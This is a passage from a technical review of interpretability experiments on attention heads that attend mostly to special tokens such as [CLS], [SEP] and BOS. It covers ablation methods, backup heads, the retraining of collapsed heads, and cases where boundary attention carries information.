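| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

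On named entities, zeroing the heads lowers the score by 0.35, but replacing their attention with fixed average matrices lowers it by only 0.03. The fixed pattern therefore avoids more than 90% of the damage from zeroing. On acceptability, however, the score falls by a third even with average matrices. Hassid and colleagues state that no drop exceeded 20%, which can only be right if they averaged over tasks first.

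The 8% figure probably understates how much these models depend on attention in normal use, because the new classifier could adapt to the altered vectors. On the models' original task of predicting hidden words, the log of the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 for the three base models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity became roughly three to four and a half times as high. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in that task. For ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, the log perplexity rose by only 0.44, though it started from a much worse score.

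In the average matrices of RoBERTa-base, tokens in about 90% of heads attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on [CLS], [SEP] or both. Some heads showed both patterns. Hassid and colleagues think these fixed patterns partly explain why the models did so well without input-dependent attention.

For a head in the second group, the average attention matrix is nearly the same as the normal one, so PAPA hardly changes the head. A small drop in performance then shows that the head's attention does not need to vary with the input, but not that the model can do without the head. If the head gets a summary of the text from [CLS], it can still do so with a fixed matrix.

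Averaging also requires each special token to be in the same column in every input. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved the final [SEP] to the end of the padded input, and in tasks with two texts they fixed the other [SEP] in the middle. Otherwise, the average matrix would have assigned much of the attention on [SEP] to ordinary words.

### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Masking a token before the softmax blocks attention to it but increases the remaining weights in the row. In class A of the worked example, masking [CLS] and the final token makes the content weights 25 times as large. Any drop in the model's performance might then come from the larger content weights rather than from the loss of the boundary tokens. The analyst can avoid this problem by subtracting the boundary tokens' contribution from the head's output and leaving the other weights unchanged.

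Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked attention in Laya, an encoder that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a special marker token that provides the option's score. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned Laya still chose the option with the correct name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their proper places fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

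As controls, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the question, the text and the other options, and between other groups of tokens. None of these controls changed the rate by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers, so the disturbance that blocking causes in the softmax cannot explain the main result.

They also mean-ablated each of the model's 448 heads in turn and measured how much this reduced the score lead of the option with the correct name. A head's attention from the markers to their own names did not predict this effect (rank correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.11). Across windows of four layers, the same kind of attention had a correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, but there were only 13 windows and they overlapped.

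The correlation of 0.01 is strong evidence against using attention weights to rank heads, but it doesn't mean that attention to names was irrelevant. Only 21 heads changed the score gap by more than one point, so most of the ranking consists of heads with tiny effects, measured on 80 questions. Some heads worked against the name, and the largest such effects were in layers 16 and 17, where attention to names was high. Heads that attend to the name but have opposite effects would lower the correlation. Mean ablation also removes everything else a head does, and because Khan and colleagues averaged over all token positions, it removed differences between positions too.

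Removing a single head never lowered the rate of following the name by more than 8.8 points. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the total positive effect. Dozens of heads apparently contribute, so even a head that reads the name can seem unimportant when removed alone.

Heads with similar scores can have different roles in other models too. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* compares two first-layer heads with almost the same normalised entropy, about 0.22, but only one had a large effect when ablated. In models that process video and audio, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing some heads with high attention to sinks improved performance, while removing others with comparably high attention reduced it.

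### Sending all attention to the first token

In a causal model, the analyst can also force a head to attend only to BOS. This puts the head in its default state, which occurs all the time in normal use, and removes only what the head would have read from other tokens. In class A of the worked example, with the same two vectors as before, this would change the output by 0.04 × 2.4, or about 0.1, whereas zero ablation would change it by 1.9.

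The analyst should test a head's role separately at each position, because the same head can behave differently across positions. In web text and code, one head in a small four-layer transformer without feed-forward networks sometimes attends to the previous few tokens and sometimes to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. It also links line breaks followed by indentation to earlier line breaks with deeper indentation. At many other positions, it attends almost entirely to BOS and EOS.

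The model ranked the correct token first on 93% of 120 prompts that required it to continue a repeated pattern. Forcing the head to attend to BOS at the one position where it used the earlier copy reduced that rate to 25%. The same change at any other position lowered the correct token's probability by less than five percentage points. On 50 prompts about indentation, forcing attention to BOS at the crucial position cut the success rate from 100% to 4%.

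An average over all positions would have mixed these large effects with many that were close to zero.

The method is less suitable for BERT because [CLS] can hold a summary of the text, so forcing a head to attend to [CLS] might increase the information the head passes on.

### Retraining collapsed heads

Heads that attend almost entirely to the first token are common targets for pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, retrained such heads instead. Schallon diagnosed heads by their average attention weight on the first token and their attention entropy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model BLOOM-1b7, 242 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, and 136 placed between 50% and 95% of their attention on the first token. Three placed over 95% there, and the remaining three had unusually low entropy.

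Schallon gave the collapsed heads random query, key and value parameters, set their output parameters to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first, and trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 heads counted as healthy. Training without the random restart revived none of the collapsed heads in 15 passes through the data. Schallon concludes that collapsed heads are "dormant" rather than redundant.

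The experiment does show that a model can learn to use such a head differently. It is weaker evidence that the revived heads are useful. "Healthy" describes only where a head attends, and the effect on predictions was mixed:

| Model | Perplexity on 12 varied prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Retrained on a specially chosen collection | 28.76 | 74.11 |
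| Retrained on web text (first round only) | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Lower perplexity is better, so each retrained model got worse on the varied prompts. The web-text model improved on new web text, which Schallon takes as a sign of specialization rather than lost capacity. But training any 300 million parameters on web text might produce the same gain, whether or not the heads had collapsed. When Schallon also reset 18 heads, 14 of them healthy, perplexity on the training domain briefly fell even further, from the original 16.99 to 12.70. Ablating the revived heads would test more directly whether the model uses them.

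Schallon's explanation for the collapse also conflicts with the paper's own figures. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to steep penalties in the later heads of each layer, but the paper lists the last head's penalty as the mildest, at 0.39 for a distance of 100, compared with 70.71 for the first head. A more plausible explanation is that only heads with mild penalties can still attend to the first token from far away.

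The results support the claim that a high share of attention on the first token does not prove that a head's place in the model is useless. But retraining creates a new head, so the results are weak evidence of what the old one did.

### Errors in carrying out an ablation

A simple programming mistake can make an ablation meaningless. In GPT-2, each attention layer combines the results of its heads through an output matrix. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined an existing implementation that zeroed part of the layer's output after this step, when every part already mixed contributions from all heads. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

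The choice of outcome also matters, because accuracy can miss a head's effect. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, and removing or altering a head could reduce the model's confidence without changing its answers. In both cases, measuring the probability of the correct answer can detect smaller effects.

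Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing them individually lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But zeroing them also affected arithmetic, and in a larger run their extra effect on copying was not significantly greater than that of random heads (p = 0.27). The five heads clearly affect GPT-2's performance, but the experiment does not show that they are specific to copying.

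### Compensation and unfamiliar values

A head may be important even if removing it does little, because other heads can make up for the loss. In an example from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three heads help the model choose "Mary" to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate, and removing them as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

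To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect before and after removing the three main heads and looked for heads whose effect grew. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the unaltered model. An inactive boundary head could be either, so a small ablation effect doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on. They argue that some components already oppose an important signal in the normal model, and that this opposition weakens as the signal does. In their tests on true and false statements, 68 of 81 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Whether backups switch on or opposition weakens, the change in the model's output after an ablation can understate what the head contributed.

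Their scale for interventions also helps judge how unfamiliar a replacement value is. For two inputs from opposite classes, 1 is a component's normal value, −1 is its value on the other input, and 0 is the midpoint. In the worked example, the boundary vector's contribution has a length of 1.92 in class A and 1.88 in class B. Mean ablation moves it to 0, but zero ablation moves it to −95 for class A. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only between −1 and 1, so an intervention this extreme cannot show how the model uses the difference between the classes.

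Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the harm from losing a component's information from the harm done by a misleading replacement value. They replace the component's output with the constant that harms the model least, and attribute any additional damage from other methods to the replacement value. On the same kind of sentence about two names, this constant typically caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Mean ablation is therefore better than zero ablation, but it can still considerably overstate how much a model depends on a component's information.

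### Why removal does not reveal what a head computes

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that had passed several common tests in three language models. Removing the heads damaged performance on a task, a simple classifier could read task information from their outputs, and restoring the normal outputs repaired most of the damage. Quirke then moved a head's output from one prompt to another that asked for a different calculation. If the output contains an instruction to add, for example, moving it into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum.

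In a Qwen model, restoring one head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage to questions about clock times. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head was evidently passing on something about the prompt in general. None of the eight representative heads or sets of heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred a specific calculation.

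These failures do not rule out such a role for the heads. The tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The method may therefore miss a real instruction when the prompt contains a competing one. The study does show that a head can pass removal and restoration tests without the analyst knowing what it computes.

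### Results for and against a content role

For a head with a high boundary share, the combination of results is more informative than any single ablation:

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation hurts, mean ablation does not | The model relies on a constant contribution |
| Neither hurts, even after removing possible backups | The head has no detectable role in this task |
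| Mean ablation hurts, an average attention matrix does not | The head passes on useful information but need not choose where to attend |
| Mean ablation hurts, and so does blocking particular content tokens | The head responds to those tokens |
| Mean ablation hurts, blocking all content tokens does not | The head reads information from a boundary token |

The first two results are evidence against a content role. The fourth is the best evidence for one, if the effect is larger than for other heads in the same layer and appears on inputs the analyst did not use to select the head. Blocking an equal number of other content tokens should have a much smaller effect. If the head is supposed to distinguish two classes, swapping its outputs between matched sentences from the two classes should also shift the prediction more than swapping them within a class.

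The last result is the easiest to misread, because the boundary token may itself hold information about the words.

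## When attention to special tokens does carry information

A head that attends mostly to special tokens can still affect a model's output. The amount of attention it gives them may depend on the words in the input, the special token may hold information the model needs, or the head may help [CLS] gather information for the output. The evidence ranges from detailed causal tests in a small protein model to a single remark in an appendix.

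### Attention to a default token as a signal

If a head attends to [SEP] only when no relevant token is present, its attention to [SEP] indicates how often something triggered the head. Suppose a head like BERT's 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, gives content tokens 0.90 of its weight in the row of a direct object and 0.02 in every other row. Its boundary share is then 0.89 in a ten-token sentence with one direct object and 0.80 in one with two. Both values are high, but the difference reflects the number of direct objects.

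In the worked example, the boundary share also differed between classes, but not for this reason. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by looking at the content share separately for each type of attending token. In the worked example, every row shifts by the same 0.02, whereas in the object–verb head the whole difference comes from the rows of direct objects.

In GPT-2, a single neuron can make a head attend more to BOS. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that removes one neuron's contribution to a head's input, then measures the change in the head's attention to BOS and in the norm of its output. For "attention deactivation neurons", higher activation increases attention to BOS and reduces the output norm. Since other parts of the model can control how much a head attends to BOS, this amount may well depend on the text.

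A head can also be part of the mechanism a model uses for a task and still attend to BOS most of the time. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces how language models learn off-by-one addition from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. Many heads in that mechanism attend to BOS, mostly at positions that play no causal role in the task.

Heads in the same model can respond to the same texts in opposite ways. One head in Llama 2 7B, mentioned earlier, attends to varied tokens in code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows another, in layer 16, that is more dormant on code and more active on Wikipedia text. A general property of the texts, such as their length, could not easily explain both patterns.

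### The Topological BERT

The best-known argument that attention to [SEP] is informative comes from a classifier that never sees the words. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks and treated each head's attention matrix as a network of tokens. In the main version, the distance between tokens i and j is

1 − max(A_ij, A_ji)

so strong attention in either direction places two tokens close together. They linked the tokens in order of distance, starting with the closest pair, and recorded the distances at which separate groups of tokens joined and at which loops appeared. They turned these records into two small images per head, or 288 per sentence, and trained an image classifier on them.

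To find out which heads the classifier relied on, they measured how strongly its output responded to small changes in each head's images, averaged over many sentences. They then trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring heads for each task. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input | Acceptability (CoLA) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Spam messages | Review excerpts (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
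| Always the more common class | 70 | 55 | 86 | 51 |
| BERT itself | 80.6 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 92.7 |
| Images from 144 heads | 81.2 | 89.4 | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Top 10 heads | 81.0 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 88.9 |
| Top 3 heads | 81.9 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Top head | 79.4 | 77.2 | 94.3 | 85.9 |

The classifier matched BERT on acceptability and spam and came within about three points of it on the two review tasks. Cutting the heads from 144 to ten lowered scores by at most 0.9 points, and on acceptability a single head did almost as well.

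Perez and Reinauer then plotted the attention maps of the top three acceptability heads for ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences. In almost all the maps, [SEP] was the strongest column. To illustrate the no-op hypothesis, they also mention a head from Clark and colleagues that attends to [SEP] unless the word is a verb. That head is not one of those selected by their own ranking.

A classifier can learn from such a head because of how the network is built. Suppose that every token, including [SEP], gives [SEP] more than half of its attention. Any two other tokens then give each other less than half, so every token's nearest neighbour is [SEP]. The tokens join the network one at a time through [SEP], each at a distance of 1 minus its weight on [SEP]. The image in effect lists these weights without identifying the tokens.

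The list has one entry for each token other than [SEP], so the classifier can also use sentence length. This probably doesn't matter for acceptability, which AlMarri could not predict from length alone. It might matter for spam, since spam messages tend to be longer.

Small variations in attention to [SEP] seem to have affected the classifier. For acceptable sentences, most entries pushed it towards the right answer, but entries at distances of about 0.7 to 0.8 pushed it towards "unacceptable". An entry in that range usually means a token whose strongest link to another token was only 0.2 to 0.3. This would fit a head whose attention moves away from its default target without concentrating on another token, although Perez and Reinauer examined only the same 20 sentences.

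### Predictive value and use by BERT

These results are strong evidence that attention to [SEP] can predict a label, and they weaken the case for discarding a head because its attention map looks empty. They are much weaker evidence that BERT uses this attention, because Perez and Reinauer did not alter any heads inside BERT.

The attention maps came from models that had learned the same task. Most of the top-scoring heads were in the later layers, where the token vectors may already reflect BERT's answer. Queries come from these vectors, so a change in the answer could shift attention to [SEP] as a by-product. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row of a head's attention can affect the answer.

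An experiment with deliberately misleading sentences suggests that the classifier does more than copy BERT's answer. Perez and Reinauer collected 89 altered film-review excerpts that made BERT change a correct answer. The classifier with all 144 heads kept its answer in 46 cases, and the one with three heads did so in 52. However, the alterations were designed to fool BERT, so almost any classifier with different weaknesses would resist some of them.

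The top-scoring heads were not essential even to the new classifier. After Perez and Reinauer removed the best ten, its accuracy on acceptability was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% with all heads. Without the best 70, the classifier failed completely in the main version but still reached 81.2% when they defined distance by the smaller of the two attention weights. The failure therefore looks like a problem in training, and the information seems to be spread across many heads.

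The useful heads also differed between tasks. The ten best heads for acceptability gave only 70.7% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 89.0% for heads chosen for film reviews. To test whether BERT relies on the selected heads, one could hold each head's attention to [SEP] at its average while BERT runs and see whether the answers change.

A similar approach can detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by language models. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* measures the average attention that each token receives from the tokens after it. For every head, it sorts these averages and gives the largest few to a logistic regression, so the input doesn't identify which tokens they belong to. Across four language models and seven datasets, this usually beat earlier detectors based on attention.

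The token with the largest average was almost always in the prompt, and was typically BOS. Lower-ranked tokens were more likely to come from the model's own answer, especially on mathematics problems, so the signal does not come from special tokens alone. This evidence is also correlational, and the paper calls for intervention studies to establish the mechanism.

### A protein model that reads from BOS

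Another reason to keep such heads is that the special token may hold useful information. Su and colleagues define attention sinks partly by their low information content and give BOS as an example. An analyst who identifies sinks only by how much attention they receive can wrongly assume that they hold little information.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, found a counterexample in ESM2-8M, a version of the protein model ESM-2 with six layers and 8 million parameters. Cells start building nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, although they often remove it later. When they hid the first amino acid, Jedryszek and Crook found that the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, which included shuffled proteins and random strings. In the other six, which each repeated a single amino acid, methionine was the model's second choice.

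To locate the source of this prediction, they set the output of each attention layer and feed-forward network to zero at the hidden position. Only zeroing the attention in layer 6 had a widespread effect, changing the prediction in 91% of sequences. Within that layer, removing head L6H8 changed it in about 65%, and the other heads hardly mattered. L6H8 attends almost exclusively to BOS, and blocking only that attention had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head.

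They also removed value vectors in L6H8 and a set of earlier heads that help it recognise the first position:

| Value vectors removed | Methionine still predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| BOS, in the earlier heads only | 82.5% |
| BOS, in the earlier heads and L6H8 | 1.8% |
| All tokens except BOS, in the earlier heads and L6H8 | 100% |

The paper identifies L6H8 as the cause of the fall to 1.8%, but that test also removed the BOS vectors from the earlier heads. Removing L6H8 entirely left about a third of the predictions intact, so L6H8 cannot account for the whole fall. Still, the last row is strong evidence that these heads need only what they read from BOS.

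The output of L6H8 also partly aligns with the direction that most increases the methionine score. Their cosine similarity was about 0.37, higher than for any other amino acid or any other head in the layer.

BOS is present whichever amino acid is hidden, so something else must restrict the methionine prediction to the first position. Jedryszek and Crook copied internal vectors from a run with the first amino acid hidden into a run with a later one hidden. Copying the BOS vectors made no difference, but copying the query of L6H8 at the hidden position produced a methionine prediction in 93% of cases. BOS therefore provides nearly the same vector each time, and the query determines whether the head attends to it.

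Other parts of the model can outweigh this signal. When Jedryszek and Crook placed a chain of alanines after the hidden first position, the methionine score stayed roughly constant while the alanine score rose with the chain's length, and alanine became the top prediction at nine or ten residues. A stripped-down model containing only the methionine mechanism also predicted methionine at 41% of later positions, while the full model predicted it at none of them.

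The information in BOS is a general expectation that proteins start with methionine, and L6H8 applies it even when it is wrong. In a test on 500 proteins that do not start with methionine, the model still predicted methionine for most of them. Comparing proteins that start with methionine with those that do not might therefore show no difference in L6H8, even though the prediction depends on that head.

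This case also makes ablations harder to interpret. If an analyst replaced L6H8's output at the first position with its average at that position, the prediction would probably survive. The head would correctly appear to add only a constant, but that constant produces the answer. The evidence comes from one very small model, and the copying experiment compared positions within a protein, so it did not directly test whether the BOS vector varies between proteins.

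### Turning BOS into a store in causal models

In a causal model, BOS can normally attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets BOS attend to every token in one layer while the model processes the prompt, and leaves the rest of the mask unchanged. Later layers can then read the result from BOS without further training.

In four models that process images and text, the method raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with prompting the same models to reason step by step. The larger Gemma model's average, for example, rose from 72.7% to 73.9%, but the model did slightly worse on a test of whether it describes objects that are not in the image.

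The improvement suggests that later layers can use information placed in BOS. However, the change also weakened the attention sink and moved attention towards the content of the prompt, which might explain some of the gain. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a similar change to the mask, used alone, brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound. The experiment shows only what BOS can do in an altered model.

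### [CLS] as a collector for the output

In an encoder, a head can also matter because it brings information to [CLS] for the output. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) studied a BERT-based model that reads a search query and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. They divided the input into [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the passage and the last [SEP], and blocked attention between these parts. The table gives the quality of the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The unaltered model scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.48.

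| Attending part | Blocked from [CLS] | Blocked from query | Blocked from passage | Blocked from all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Query | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| First [SEP] | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Passage | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Last [SEP] | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The [CLS] row of the attention matrix was essential. When [CLS] could not read anything, the ranking was no better than random. This was almost bound to happen, because the relevance score comes from [CLS]. The more informative result is that the [CLS] column was not essential, since no other part of the input needed to read from [CLS].

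Averaging over rows can hide a head that brings information from the text into [CLS]. Suppose that in a 100-token input, a head's [CLS] row attends only to words in the query and passage, and the other 99 rows attend only to [SEP]. The head's boundary share is 0.99, but its [CLS] row might carry the information the model needs for its answer. A filter that removes heads with a high boundary share would discard this head.

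Blocking [CLS] from any single part of the input had little effect, presumably because the same information could reach it by other routes. This also limits what we can conclude about [SEP] from the experiment. The two [SEP] tokens seem dispensable when the model can use every other route, but they might matter if [CLS] could not read the query and passage directly. Vast and colleagues conclude that heads with nothing to match attend by default to [SEP], and also to [CLS] in the early and middle layers. On this account, [CLS] is first a default target, and later the model uses it to collect evidence of relevance.

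Image models also have informative [CLS] rows. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, trained simple classifiers to identify the type of object in a picture from attention maps alone. For DINOv2, maps of where [CLS] attends gave 95.1% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the central patch's maps and 67.6% for a random patch's. The maps left out attention to [CLS] itself, so they showed only how attention was distributed over the image.

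In another experiment, Erel and colleagues masked the most important tokens in image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. They excluded [CLS] from the masking because it ranked first in almost all heads and layers and masking it caused an "extreme drop in accuracy", which they do not quantify.

In the search model, by contrast, blocking other tokens from reading [CLS] did no harm. The image models may store information in [CLS] that the patches need. But if many heads attend to [CLS] by default, masking it would make them mix in patches they normally ignore, and accuracy would fall even if [CLS] contained nothing useful. The search model's heads could still default to [SEP], which might be why masking [CLS] did no harm there. The accuracy drop in the image models is a good reason not to delete the [CLS] column from a running model, but we can't tell from it what the column carries.

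### Functional heads with raised boundary attention

Some heads with a known function attend more to boundary tokens than other heads do, though still not very much. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studies how the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. It identifies the heads that matter for this task and groups them by behaviour. Induction heads attend from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy, and they are the first heads to favour the correct amino acid.

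The paper reports the average of each group's attention to BOS and its attention to EOS. Doubling that average gives the boundary share:

| Group of heads | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fixed relative position | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Preference for certain amino acids | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If attention were spread evenly across a protein of 200 amino acids, the two tokens would receive a combined share of 0.01. The induction heads are well above that level but far from degenerate. Pomerants and colleagues also report significant differences between the groups, but they had grouped the heads partly by boundary attention, so the significance test adds little.

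Where there is no repeat to match, the induction heads in ESM-3 seem to spread much of their attention, so attending to BOS or EOS can be only part of what they do there. Their largest attention weight was about 2.7 times as high for tokens inside the repeats as for tokens outside them. If they had put nearly all their attention on one boundary token outside the repeats, the largest weight there would also have been high.

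### The objection to excluding special tokens

Rogers and colleagues object to studying only attention between words. They name two 2019 studies that excluded special tokens, one by Lin and colleagues and the other by Htut and colleagues.

This objection applies especially to negative results, which both studies reported. Htut and colleagues could not extract full syntactic trees from BERT's heads, and Lin and colleagues found that attention weights only weakly indicated which subject goes with which verb. But other researchers recovered syntactic trees from BERT's token vectors, so the model contained syntactic information that the word-to-word weights did not reveal, whether or not any of it passed through [CLS].

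Excluding special tokens is sound when the question concerns only relations between content tokens, because it doesn't change the ratios between their attention weights. Clark and colleagues' accuracy figure for head 8-10 is valid in this sense, and so is the finding that some heads in protein models link amino acids that touch.

The analyst also needs the excluded attention when making claims about how often a head behaves this way, how much it contributes to the model's output, or whether it responds to a difference between two classes of text.
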